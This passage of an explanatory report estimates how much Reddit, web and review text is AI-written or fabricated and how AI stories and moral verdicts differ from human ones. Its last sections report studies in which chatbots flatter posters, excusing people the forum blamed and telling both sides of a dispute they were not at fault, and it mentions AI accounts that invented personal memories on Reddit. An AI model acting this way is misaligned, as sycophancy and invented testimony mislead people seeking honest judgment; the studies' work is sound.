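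A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Let f be the fraction of stories that are invented, p the share of honest stories with some feature, and q the share of invented stories that have it. The share in the whole record is then

(1 − f)p + fq.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a tenth of all stories are invented, and that weddings appear in 5% of honest stories and 30% of invented ones. Weddings then appear in 7.5% of all stories instead of 5%. The error about conduct is larger: if 20% of the honest wedding stories and 90% of the invented ones feature an outrageous bride, the combined figure is 48%, more than twice the rate in the honest ones. The commenters may still have judged every bride sincerely, and a model could learn from them how people judge outrageous brides, but it would greatly overestimate how common such brides are.

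Even without the lies, the stories would not be a representative sample. Reagle cites estimates that about 64% of Reddit's users are men and about 97% of its posts and comments are in English. The moderators of r/AmItheAsshole also forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, which excludes much of what people quarrel about.

### What AI changes

The obvious change is that invented stories now take less time and work to write. Madison wrote about 25 letters in more than two years, and CartoonsHateHer's 77 hoaxes came from a hobby that lasted over a decade. The Zurich accounts posted 1,783 comments in four months, which a chatbot wrote and people checked. Comments are shorter than stories, but a chatbot can write either in seconds.

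By making stories easy to produce, chatbots probably also change which ones people invent. A human hoaxer wants a reaction and has little reason to spend an evening writing about a dull disagreement over the dishes. But someone who needs believable histories for forty accounts has good reason to generate such stories. Fabrication could then spread into the ordinary cases that hoaxers used to leave alone, where readers are least suspicious and where a model would learn most of its everyday norms. This prediction is based on motives, and nobody quoted here has measured it.

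Human hoaxers have different obsessions, so some of their errors cancel out, but AI-written stories come from a handful of models and may lean the same way. In survey statistics, n observations with an average pairwise correlation of ρ tell you as much about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at only 0.01, ten thousand stories tell you about as much as 99 independent ones. Human hoaxers' stories are correlated too, because hoaxers copy whatever recently went viral. CartoonsHateHer says that posts beginning "My husband is obsessed with" some niche thing became so popular that they are nearly always fake. The comparison therefore depends on how much higher the correlation is for AI-written stories.

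A former advice columnist writing in Defector's *Against "Slop"* doesn't much mind fake letters, which are an open secret of the trade, because a person who makes up a problem still reveals a bias or a fantasy. The columnist thinks a letter from ChatGPT reveals neither, but admits to having no fully coherent reason for the distinction. There is a fairly good one. A hoaxer has to judge what other people will believe and what will outrage them, so a successful hoax contains some second-hand evidence of current norms. A chatbot's letter relies on older text for both. A person who prompts the chatbot and picks the best draft adds some human judgment, but the Zurich system shows that a model can pick the draft too.

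Researchers could test whether this is a new problem or more of the old one. Madison, Valentine and CartoonsHateHer have together identified well over a hundred stories as their own inventions. Someone could compare those with AI-written stories on the same subjects, and compare both with accounts known to be true, though it would be hard to collect enough verified accounts of quarrels. If the human and AI inventions differ from the true accounts in the same direction and are about equally varied, AI has only increased the number of invented stories. The timing of changes in the stories would be stronger evidence. Human hoaxes tend to follow what readers have recently enjoyed. If the conduct described in forum stories shifted abruptly whenever a new version of a popular chatbot replaced the old one, with no matching change in forum users' lives, that would be hard to explain as the old kind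 of lying.

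## How much of Reddit, review sites and the web is written by AI

Researchers have many estimates of how much text is AI-written but almost none of how much is fabricated, because detectors test only for AI writing. In 2026, estimates of the AI-written share ranged from about 2% of replies on Reddit to about half of new articles on the web. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted and how.

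### From flagged texts to a percentage

Most detectors are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Both kinds give each text a score, and researchers usually count a text as AI-written if its score is above a threshold they choose.

The share that a detector flags is not the true share. Let s be the fraction of texts that are AI-written, r the detector's recall (the fraction of AI-written texts that it catches) and f its false positive rate (the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags). The flagged share o is then

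o = rs + f(1 − s),

and solving for the true share gives

s = (o − f) / (r − f).

Small shares of AI-written text are much harder to measure than large ones. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, both made-up figures. On a forum where 1% of posts are AI-written, it would flag about 2.9% of all posts, and more than two thirds of those would be human-written. On a site where the true share is 40%, it would flag about 37%, which is close enough for most purposes. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps in estimating the false positive rate, because nearly everything a detector flags in it must be a false positive.

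Estimates also depend on whether they count text written only partly by AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that when the detection company Pangram scanned articles on X, it classified 23.9% as fully AI-written and another 22.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The AI share could fairly be reported as either about a quarter or nearly half. A true story that its author asked a chatbot to tidy might fall into either group, depending on how much the chatbot changed.

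AI detectors are less reliable on short texts, so many studies leave out anything under about 50 words. People also have less reason to ask a chatbot for a one-line reply than for a long post. A study of long posts will therefore tend to find a higher share of AI-written text than a study of everything on the same site.

Estimates of how much text is AI-written can depend more on which text is sampled than on which detector is used. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite, a digital marketing agency, estimates that about half of online news articles, blog posts and listicles are mainly AI-written, and that the share has held steady for more than a year. Marketers produce that kind of page in bulk, so the figure is a poor guide to how much personal writing, such as a post about a fight with a sister, is AI-written.

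### What Pangram's users saw on Reddit

The largest recent sample from Reddit comes from Pangram itself. In April 2026 the company released a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. By the end of June, users who agreed to share their results had supplied 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from Reddit, LinkedIn, Medium, Substack and X. About 368,000 of them came from Reddit.

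On Reddit, 3% of texts between 50 and 250 words were fully AI-written, compared with 13% of longer ones, according to the chart in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. On LinkedIn, the rates were 30% and 41%. PPC Land reports that 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts, the ones that start a thread, were AI-written, while 98.1% of replies were human-written. A top-level post was 5.25 times as likely to be AI-written as a reply of similar length, so length doesn't explain this gap.

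The 13% rate for long texts probably covers posts and replies together. Reddit's overall rate was 4.4%, which is about what rates of 3% for short texts and 13% for long ones would average to if most texts were short. If these rates covered only top-level posts, about 86% of those posts would have to be longer than 250 words to produce the 11.6% average, which seems unlikely. The rate for long top-level posts, where people tell their stories, may therefore be somewhat above 13%.

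Pangram says the replies are clean because Reddit's spam rules work well against accounts that post many automatic replies. An account that submits one AI-written story a week doesn't stand out in the same way.

This pattern is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about norms, since the replies contain the verdicts. But the scan skipped short replies. The average reply on r/AmItheAsshole has only 57 words in the collection by Botzer and colleagues, so a large part of the forum's verdicts must fall below Pangram's minimum length.

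The AI-written share also depends on whether one counts words or posts. In the same collection, an average story of 381 words came with about 9,600 words of replies. If AI wrote 13% of the stories and 2% of the replies, it would have produced only about 2.4% of the words in an average thread. Nearly all the judgments that a model trained on whole threads learned to predict would then be written by people, but AI would have written about one in eight of the stories being judged.

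Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people worry about AI text. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company also has a partnership with Substack, one of the five platforms in the scan. The magazine cites an independent 2025 University of Chicago study in which the detector's error rates were essentially zero on medium-length and long passages. Pangram puts its false positive rate at one in 10,000. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, false positives would account for only about one percentage point of the 13%.

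The sample is a bigger concern than the detector. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a likely lower bound, because people who install a detector probably block or mute accounts that post AI text. That's plausible, but some people may have installed it because their favorite forums were full of AI text. The scan also covers only what these users saw, so it misses posts that moderators removed quickly and posts that nobody voted up. The published Reddit rates cover the whole site, so they don't show whether advice forums have more or less AI text than the rest.

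In an older study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran their own detector on 982,440 Reddit comments. The share it flagged rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in July 2024. But the detector also wrongly flagged 1.70% of Reddit texts that people had written before chatbots were common, so people probably wrote a good part of the 2.45%. With recall close to 100%, the formula above puts the true share of AI-written comments in July 2024 at about 0.8%, or about 1.2% if the 1.31% from early 2022 is used as the false positive rate.

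These were comments, so the fair comparison is with Pangram's figure for replies. AI seems to have written around 1% of Reddit comments in 2024 and perhaps 2% of the longer ones in 2026, though the two detectors differ too much to establish that the share doubled. Sun and colleagues' detector did find AI text elsewhere. The share it flagged rose from 1.77% to 37.03% on the blogging site Medium. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, it peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by the autumn of 2024.

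### Advice forums

The available figures for individual advice forums are hard to trust. Some come from Jonathan Gillham, the founder of Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector. Gillham's *Are You Getting Advice from a Human or Bot?* puts the AI-written share of r/AmItheAsshole at 12.54% in 2023, with a peak of 30% that November. It also reports 8% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and zero from 2020 to 2022. For r/relationship_advice, it reports 7.52% in 2022 but only 2.33% in 2023, the first full year ChatGPT was available. Swings like these suggest small samples, an unreliable detector or both.

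The company's estimate for Reddit as a whole has similar problems. Lambert's *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025* relies on 497 posts, which the company found by searching for 50 unrelated nouns. The detector flagged 73 of them, or 14.7%, up from 13% the year before. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the rise could easily be chance. Lambert also reports that the share grew by 146.3% between 2021 and 2024, which implies that the detector had already flagged about 5% of posts in 2021. If those were false positives and the rate hadn't changed, the true share in 2025 would be nearer 10%. That is close to Pangram's 11.6% for top-level posts, but the company behind Lambert's estimate collected its posts by search and used a newer version of its detector, so the agreement is weak evidence.

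Academic measurements of advice forums are rarer. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) included R/AITAH in its sample of 51 large forums and found that the AI-written share peaked at 9% in some communities. The most careful recent work is Ibrahim and Zaki's *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). They studied 29 support forums where people want to hear from another person, including r/relationship_advice, r/confession and r/stepparents, and 26 forums for practical advice on subjects such as law and taxes. They compared both groups with hobby forums such as r/knitting, where people mostly share projects and have less reason to use a chatbot. Their sample doesn't include r/AmItheAsshole.

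Ibrahim and Zaki averaged the detector's scores instead of applying a threshold. They sampled up to 100 posts a month from each forum, for 2021–22 and again for 2024–25, and tested whether the average had changed more in one kind of forum than in the hobby forums. If a detector always scores a certain kind of human writer too high, the error appears in both periods and cancels out.

Four language models wrote posts to match the titles of 300 real ones, which provided a scale for converting scores into AI-written shares. Those posts scored between 1.56 and 2.48 units above the human average, depending on the model. Between the two periods, the average score for support forums rose 0.075 units relative to the hobby forums. Dividing that rise by 2.48 and by 1.56 implies that the AI-written share rose 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points more in support forums than in hobby forums. For practical advice,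 the extra rise was 2.1 to 3.4 points.

This figure is the difference between the support and hobby forums, not the total share of posts written by AI. If AI wrote 5% of posts in the hobby forums, it would have written roughly 8 to 10% in the support forums, but the study doesn't establish the hobby forums' share. Oddly, average scores fell in every group, which means that Reddit posts looked slightly less machine-like in 2024–25 than before ChatGPT. The support forums show a relative increase only because their scores fell less. Ibrahim and Zaki treat the general fall as drift across the whole platform, which is reasonable, but they acknowledge that a change in who was posting could produce the same result.

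The study's evidence on comments is weaker. For three of the four models, the first detector could barely distinguish AI-written replies from human ones. A second detector did better with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but still missed many replies from the other two. The share of comments it flagged as AI-written rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points more in support forums than in hobby forums. So the best study of advice forums is consistent with Pangram's finding that replies have changed little, as far as these detectors can measure.

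The same paper tests whether ChatGPT drove people to stop posting. In the six months after its release, posting in the practical forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the data exclude a fall of more than 3.4%. Posting in support forums fell by about 2%, well within the range expected by chance. Those forums had been growing by roughly 11% a year relative to the hobby forums, so ChatGPT might have halted their growth. But when Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, the results for support forums varied so widely that a small fall was not unusual. Six months in early 2023 is also too short a period to show how false accusations and AI-written threads affect a forum over several years.

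### One web page in ten

The best current estimate for the web as a whole comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that AI developers have long used as a source of pretraining data.

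In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The detector, an open model from Pangram, scores each page from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI. Bestvater and colleagues counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited heavily. The detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake, so the corrected figure for 2026 is about 9%.

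In samples from the first half of 2026, the share written by AI was 9.4% for addresses ending in .com, 4.6% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The .com share was 5.5% in the first half of 2025 and 3.8% a year before that, so it's still rising quickly.

To check the detector, the researchers also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors can agree on those without much skill. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the two models flagged on average only about 5% of the pages, so disagreeing on 4% is a lot. They were much closer on the overall share of pages flagged as AI-written in each snapshot, which is what the study needed. But both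 models come from Pangram, so a blind spot in the company's methods could affect both. Comparing the detector with a rival's would have been a harder test.

The 10% figure includes pages from before ChatGPT's release, which lower it. Among pages with a later publication date, 35% showed signs of AI authorship, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites by another method. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a date, and they aren't a random selection. A rough check suggests that they overstate the share of AI text. If the detector flagged 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones, newer pages would have to make up about a quarter of the snapshot to produce a total of 10%. If they make up more than that, the undated newer pages must contain less AI text than the dated ones.

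The distinction between new and accumulated pages also helps explain why Pew found a rising AI-written share while Graphite found a flat one. If AI kept writing the same fraction of new pages every year, its share of the whole web, and so of what a crawler collects, would still rise for years as new pages accumulated and old ones disappeared.

### Reviews as a record of fair treatment

Reviews of restaurants, shops and products also contain many everyday norms. For example, a diner might wait fifty minutes for a main course, get an apology and a free dessert from the waiter, and leave three stars, writing that the service was slow but the staff made up for it. A model can learn from this that fifty minutes is too long, that an apology and a free dessert partly make up for it, and that a reasonable complaint mentions the apology. Over millions of reviews, it learns what customers consider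 fair service, how much anger they think a late parcel justifies, and how people sincerely praise a plumber.

A reviewer both describes an experience and rates it, so in a fake review the story and the rating are both false. A false forum story can still draw sincere judgments from readers, but a fake review usually draws, at most, a "helpful" vote from other customers.

Knight and Bart (2023), in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, made one of the first measurements. They ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,237 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 122,927 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. The share of Yelp reviews flagged as AI-written rose from about 1.5% before ChatGPT to 3.5% in early 2023, then settled at around 2.5%. On Amazon it rose from about 3% to 6%. Subtracting the pre-ChatGPT rates as false positives leaves roughly one percentage point for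 Yelp and three for Amazon.

Knight and Bart also found that readers responded differently to flagged reviews after ChatGPT's release. Before it, flagged reviews on Amazon got more "helpful" votes than unflagged ones, probably because they were careful human reviews that resembled machine writing. Afterward, they got fewer, by about 15% of a standard deviation, and the result for "useful" votes on Yelp was similar. This is decent evidence that the detector had begun to catch something new, and that customers found it less informative. Flagged and unflagged reviews had similar star ratings.

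That last finding didn't hold in a later sample from Amazon. Pangram collected 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products and found that 909 were AI-written (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). Of the AI-written reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human ones. Because only 3% of the reviews were AI-written, they raised the overall share of five-star reviews only slightly, from 59% to about 59.5%.

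Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge appeared on 93% of the AI-written reviews. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. Many of these reviewers may have bought the product and asked a chatbot to write down what they thought, but the badge doesn't prove this, since a seller can also arrange a purchase.

Detectors are of limited use for much of this material. The average review on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses, is 33 words long, below Pangram's minimum. ABC News reports in *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* that Balázs Kovács of Yale has found that people can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones and that short reviews may fool some detectors too. Training a detector specially for reviews doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained one that was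 almost perfect on AI-written reviews like those in its training set but did worse on a broader collection of texts.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of AI without using a detector. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the week before with the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it has linked the review to a confirmed purchase or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that people who use AI to manipulate ratings mostly leave unverified reviews. If AI was being used this way, unverified reviews should change after those dates while verified ones stay the same.

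Unverified reviews became slightly harsher. Relative to verified ones, their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points, their share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points, and their average rating dropped by 0.017 stars. New AI models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little of it. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. They add that Trustpilot's filters, which remove about 6% of reviews as fake, may be better at catching businesses that praise themselves than those that attack others.

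Genuine complaints could also make unverified reviews more negative after a new model is released. The model attracts ordinary users too, and a chatbot may make it easier for customers with real grievances to write reviews. The comparison with verified reviews would also be less reliable if verified reviewers used AI as freely as they seem to on Amazon, though the two sites verify reviews differently. The study measures only how reviews change after each new release, so it can't give the total share written by AI.

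AI-written reviews seem to make Amazon customers look easier to please than they are, and may make Trustpilot customers look harsher. A model trained on both sites wouldn't necessarily learn the right average, because people review toothbrushes and insurance companies for different reasons.

Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, and Google blocked or removed 240 million that broke its rules, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). These totals include fake reviews written by people, so they don't measure the amount of AI text. The reviews that a crawler would copy from public pages are those left after this filtering.

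### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made fake reviews easier to punish. It unanimously adopted its Consumer Review Rule in August 2024, effective that October (Gennaro, 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*). The rule bans fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. It also bans businesses from paying for positive reviews, suppressing bad ones, or hiding that a reviewer works for the company or is related to someone there. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

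The rule targets false accounts of experience, not AI-written text as such. Spero's article overstates the rule by saying that leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal under federal law. A chatbot's account of a hotel stay that never happened is a fake review, but a guest who has a chatbot polish an honest complaint about a real stay hasn't misrepresented anything.

Enforcement started slowly. The FTC took its first public step on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). The rule also lets the agency seek penalties directly in federal court, a power that The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) treats as the start of an age of enforcement. The FTC and the Department of Justice have since used it in a complaint against Premium Home Service that also involves Illinois. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar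 suit at the same time, Inside Privacy reports. A few cases won't change what a web crawl contains, but large fines could discourage businesses from buying fake reviews in bulk.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Dates | Sample | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's scan, in PPC Land and The Decoder | April–June 2026 | About 368,000 Reddit texts of 50 words or more, seen by users of its extension | Pangram's commercial classifier | 13% of long texts and 3% of short ones; 11.6% of top-level posts; at most 2% of replies |
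| Sun and colleagues | January 2022–July 2024 | 982,440 Reddit comments | Their own classifier, with 1.70% false positives | Flagged share rose from 1.31% to 2.45% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 2021–22 and 2024–25 | Posts in support and hobby forums on Reddit | Change in average detector score | Rose 3.0 to 4.8 points more in support forums; no total |
| Lambert | 2025 | 497 Reddit posts found by keyword | Originality.ai's classifier | 14.7%, with many likely false positives |
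| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | 10,000 pages from Common Crawl | Pangram's open classifier, including edited text | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated pages since ChatGPT |
| Graphite, in Axios | May 2026 | Online articles, blog posts and listicles | Graphite's own analysis | About 50% |
| Knight and Bart | January 2022–autumn 2023 | 79,237 Yelp and 122,927 Amazon reviews | ZeroGPT | Yelp from 1.5% to 2.5%; Amazon from 3% to 6% |
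| Spero | July 2025 | 30,000 front-page Amazon reviews | Pangram's classifier | 3% |
| Lerman and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 2.8 million Trustpilot reviews near OpenAI releases and price cuts | Change in ratings, with no detector | No total |

Pew's 10% estimate is the most relevant to training data because its pages came from an archive that developers use. But it describes the raw archive, and developers filter out low-quality pages before training and may give some sources more weight than others. The study also counts a two-paragraph product page and a long discussion thread as one page each, although a model learns far more from the thread. Most of the pages probably have nothing to do with manners.

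Pangram's Reddit figures are the closest available for stories, but they describe what people were reading in the spring of 2026, and a developer's archive goes back much further. If half of the long posts in the archive were older than ChatGPT and AI had written 13% of the rest, AI's share of all the long posts would be 6.5%, or less if AI wrote fewer posts in 2023 than it does now. A developer who used only recent posts, to keep up with current norms, would get 13% or more.

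## How AI-written stories and verdicts differ from human ones

AI's share of the text matters only as far as AI writing differs from human writing. The best test would compare human and AI stories on the same subjects and count who does what in each. The main studies of stories are less direct, measuring the tone of Reddit comments, the mood of new websites and the plots of AI fiction. The evidence on verdicts is better, because researchers can show a model the same post that people judged.

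### More praise, less shared experience

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli compared human and AI-written comments in 51 large Reddit forums from January 2022 to December 2024. They sorted the forums into five types. The "social support" type includes r/relationship_advice, r/AITAH and r/offmychest, and the "discussion" type includes r/politics and r/changemyview.

The study classified a comment as AI-written only if it had at least 250 tokens, roughly 190 words, and the detector gave a probability of AI authorship of 99% or more. About nine million comments were long enough. A 95% threshold would have doubled the estimated AI share, so the "human" group probably contains some AI text.

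The main analysis covers comments, not the opening posts in which people tell their stories. Software scored each comment for six social signals, including "praise" (thanks and admiration), "support" (sympathy and practical help) and "similarity" (shared interests or experience, as when someone replies that her sister did the same thing to her).

| Type of forum | Stronger in AI comments | Stronger in human comments |
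|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Praise, support | Knowledge, similarity |
| Social support | Praise, support | Knowledge, similarity |
| Discussion | Praise, knowledge | Support, conflict, similarity |
| Identity (such as r/teenagers) | Praise | Knowledge, fun, conflict, similarity |
| Casual chat | Praise, support | Knowledge, similarity |

AI comments offered more praise and showed less similarity than human comments in all five types of forum, and they were warmer in three. Discussion forums were an exception, because people there support their allies as well as attack their opponents, and AI comments did less of both.

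The scoring method gives long comments lower scores, and AI comments were longer (339 words on average in support forums, against 265 for human ones). Length could therefore explain part of the shortage of shared experience, but it would tend to make the extra praise look smaller, so the praise result is firmer. The detector may also have selected for warmth, because it flags predictable text, and "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is predictable whether a person or an AI writes it.

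If the shortage of shared experience is real, it matters more for norms than the praise does. A commenter who writes "my father-in-law did this at our wedding, and we never invited him again" adds a second story to the thread, and with it evidence about what people do that a merely sympathetic reply lacks. A chatbot can invent such a memory, as the Zurich accounts did, but inventing one is worse than leaving it out.

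An appendix repeats the analysis for opening posts. The AI-written ones also expressed more support and less conflict, knowledge and similarity. Social-support forums supplied 81% of the posts in the sample but only 71% of those the detector flagged, so the detector flagged their posts at a lower rate than posts from other forums.

### Readers don't vote the AI comments down

Voting may not keep AI text out of the most visible places. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human and AI comments within the same forum and month, wherever both groups had at least 50 comments. They found no reliable difference in 76 of the 102 comparisons. The AI comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one.

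Ten of those 25 came from r/relationship_advice, between December 2022 and November 2024. The average effect there was a Cliff's delta of 0.28. Cliff's delta is the share of all possible pairs of AI and human comments in which the AI comment scores higher, minus the share in which the human comment does. If there were no ties, 0.28 would mean that the AI comment scored higher in 64% of pairs.

Readers may have preferred the AI comments for reasons other than their content. The comments were matched by forum and month, but not by topic, length or how early they appeared. Seven of the cases come from r/teenagers. Some of those date from months before ChatGPT existed, when the detector was mostly picking up repetitive text without punctuation. The result for relationship advice is harder to dismiss because it recurred over two years.

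Among opening posts, AI posts received higher vote scores than human ones in r/AITAH in four quarters and in r/offmychest in two, but lower scores in one quarter each in r/changemyview and r/tifu (where people confess to their blunders). A developer who kept only popular posts would therefore sometimes have raised the share of AI posts from r/AITAH and r/offmychest, two of the forums that matter most for stories.

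### New websites are more cheerful and more alike

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for similar differences across the web. They drew monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They took each site's longest paragraph, dropped those that were under 100 words or not in English, and ran the rest through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-written or AI-assisted.

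The study measured variety of meaning with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The average similarity between two AI sites was 0.070, against 0.053 between two human ones, on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The AI figure is a third higher, though both are close to zero because most pairs of websites are unrelated. The difference in mood was much larger, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 for AI sites and 0.34 for human sites.

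The team found no significant association between AI text and four other things people commonly fear: more factual errors, fewer links, more padding and a more uniform style. The style result differed most from public expectations, since 83% of the Americans they surveyed expected individual styles to disappear. But the style test compared three-letter sequences, a crude way to recognize a voice, and 33 monthly samples could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

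People use chatbots more for some kinds of websites than for others. If plumbers' home pages are mostly AI-written and angry personal blogs mostly aren't, AI sites will look more cheerful and more alike even if chatbots don't change how either kind is written. A fairer comparison holds the subject fixed. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) does this for news and finds that AI can increase variety. The AI articles were still more positive than the human ones for all three models in the study. The cheerfulness therefore seems to come at least partly from the models, while the loss of variety may depend on how people use them.

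### One festival in 236 countries

A positive tone needn't change what happens in a story. The most striking evidence about plots comes from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025). Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries (11,800 in all), changing only the nationality in a one-line request.

The AI-written stories had the same plot for nearly every country. A woman returns from the city to a small town where people have lost touch with their traditions, or where a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay. The Norwegian version adds forest spirits. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian heroines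 want to leave their village for an education, but many come back.

These stories contain almost no romance, and real conflicts appear only in softened form. Problems end in reconciliation, and almost nobody has to give anything up. If chatbot-written forum posts followed the same pattern, a model trained on them would learn that family quarrels usually end with an apology and that a frank talk usually works.

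That step is a guess, because a request for a "potential American story" leaves nearly everything to the model, while someone who wants votes on r/AITAH will ask for specific content, such as a dreadful mother-in-law, and the model will supply it. Rettberg and Wigers also had no matching set of human stories, and they note that Hallmark's television films have followed a single formula for years without AI.

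Other studies also find that AI-written stories resemble one another, but how harmonious the stories are depends on the genre. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of AI-written Chinese fiction, DeepSeek continued the same opening five times. All five versions went from amnesia through discovery and rising conflict to a new power and a battle. *Style over Story* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which the same odd details recurred across stories, even when different models wrote them. An AI-written forum story may therefore contain plenty of conflict, but a thousand of them probably contain less varied conflicts than a thousand stories invented by people.

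### The same posts, judged by people and by models

On r/AmItheAsshole, researchers can compare a model's verdict directly with the community's. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 2,000 posts on which the top reply had blamed the poster and 2,000 on which it had not, and asked for a one-label answer, YTA or NTA. The last column of the table, calculated from the models' error rates, shows how often each model would blame the poster on a forum where people do so 36% of the time.

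| Model | Blamed the poster when the forum did | Blamed the poster when the forum did not | Overall blame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 15% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 47% | 60% |
| Average of eight models | 56% | 25% | 36% |

GPT-4o found no fault with more than half of the people the forum had blamed. One of them had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park after finding no bins. The top reply said that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins, while GPT-4o praised the poster for intending to clean up.

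The average model blamed posters exactly as often as people did, but it disagreed with the forum on a third of the posts. It was too lenient toward some people and too harsh toward others, and these differences cancelled out, so they would not show up in a comparison of overall blame rates.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of this research, covers eleven models, including GPT-5, and also examines how they phrase their answers. On posts where the forum blamed the poster, the models' replies comforted the poster 50 percentage points more often than the top human replies did, and avoided plain guidance 57 points more often.

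This version also tests whether models follow unusual norms or side with whoever is speaking. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models told both narrators that they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and the smallest Llama model in 68%. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's later audit of the test, found less of this in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

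The 48% can't be compared with a human figure, because no forum readers judged the retold versions. People also hear only one side of a story, and a skilful account by the guilty party would surely persuade some of them. The variation between models is better evidence, because they all read the same pairs.

### Verdicts without labels

The wording of the request matters about as much as the choice of model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had four models judge each post as written and in eleven altered versions. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than changed when the models judged the same post twice. Retelling the same events from another point of view, or without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3%.

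Some verdicts changed in unexpected directions. One man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, the opposite of what mere flattery of the user would produce.

Dropping the labels had the largest effect. On a sample chosen to include many difficult cases, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of their answers when they had to pick a label, but in 9.2% when they received only the story, with no instructions. A fifth of these free answers contained no verdict. Another model sorted them into categories, which is a source of error, but human checkers agreed fairly well on whether an answer blamed the narrator.

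In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) found a similar reluctance even when the user asked outright who was wrong. Three of their four models offered observations more often than explicit judgments. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a clear opinion 65% of the time. None of the four declined to answer.

So the AI verdicts that reach a forum vary with the prompt and the forum's format. Someone who pastes a post into a chatbot and asks for a reply in the style of r/AmItheAsshole will get a label, sometimes a harsh one. On r/relationship_advice, which has no labels, an AI reply pasted into a thread is more likely to be kind and vague.

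### Fewer reasons

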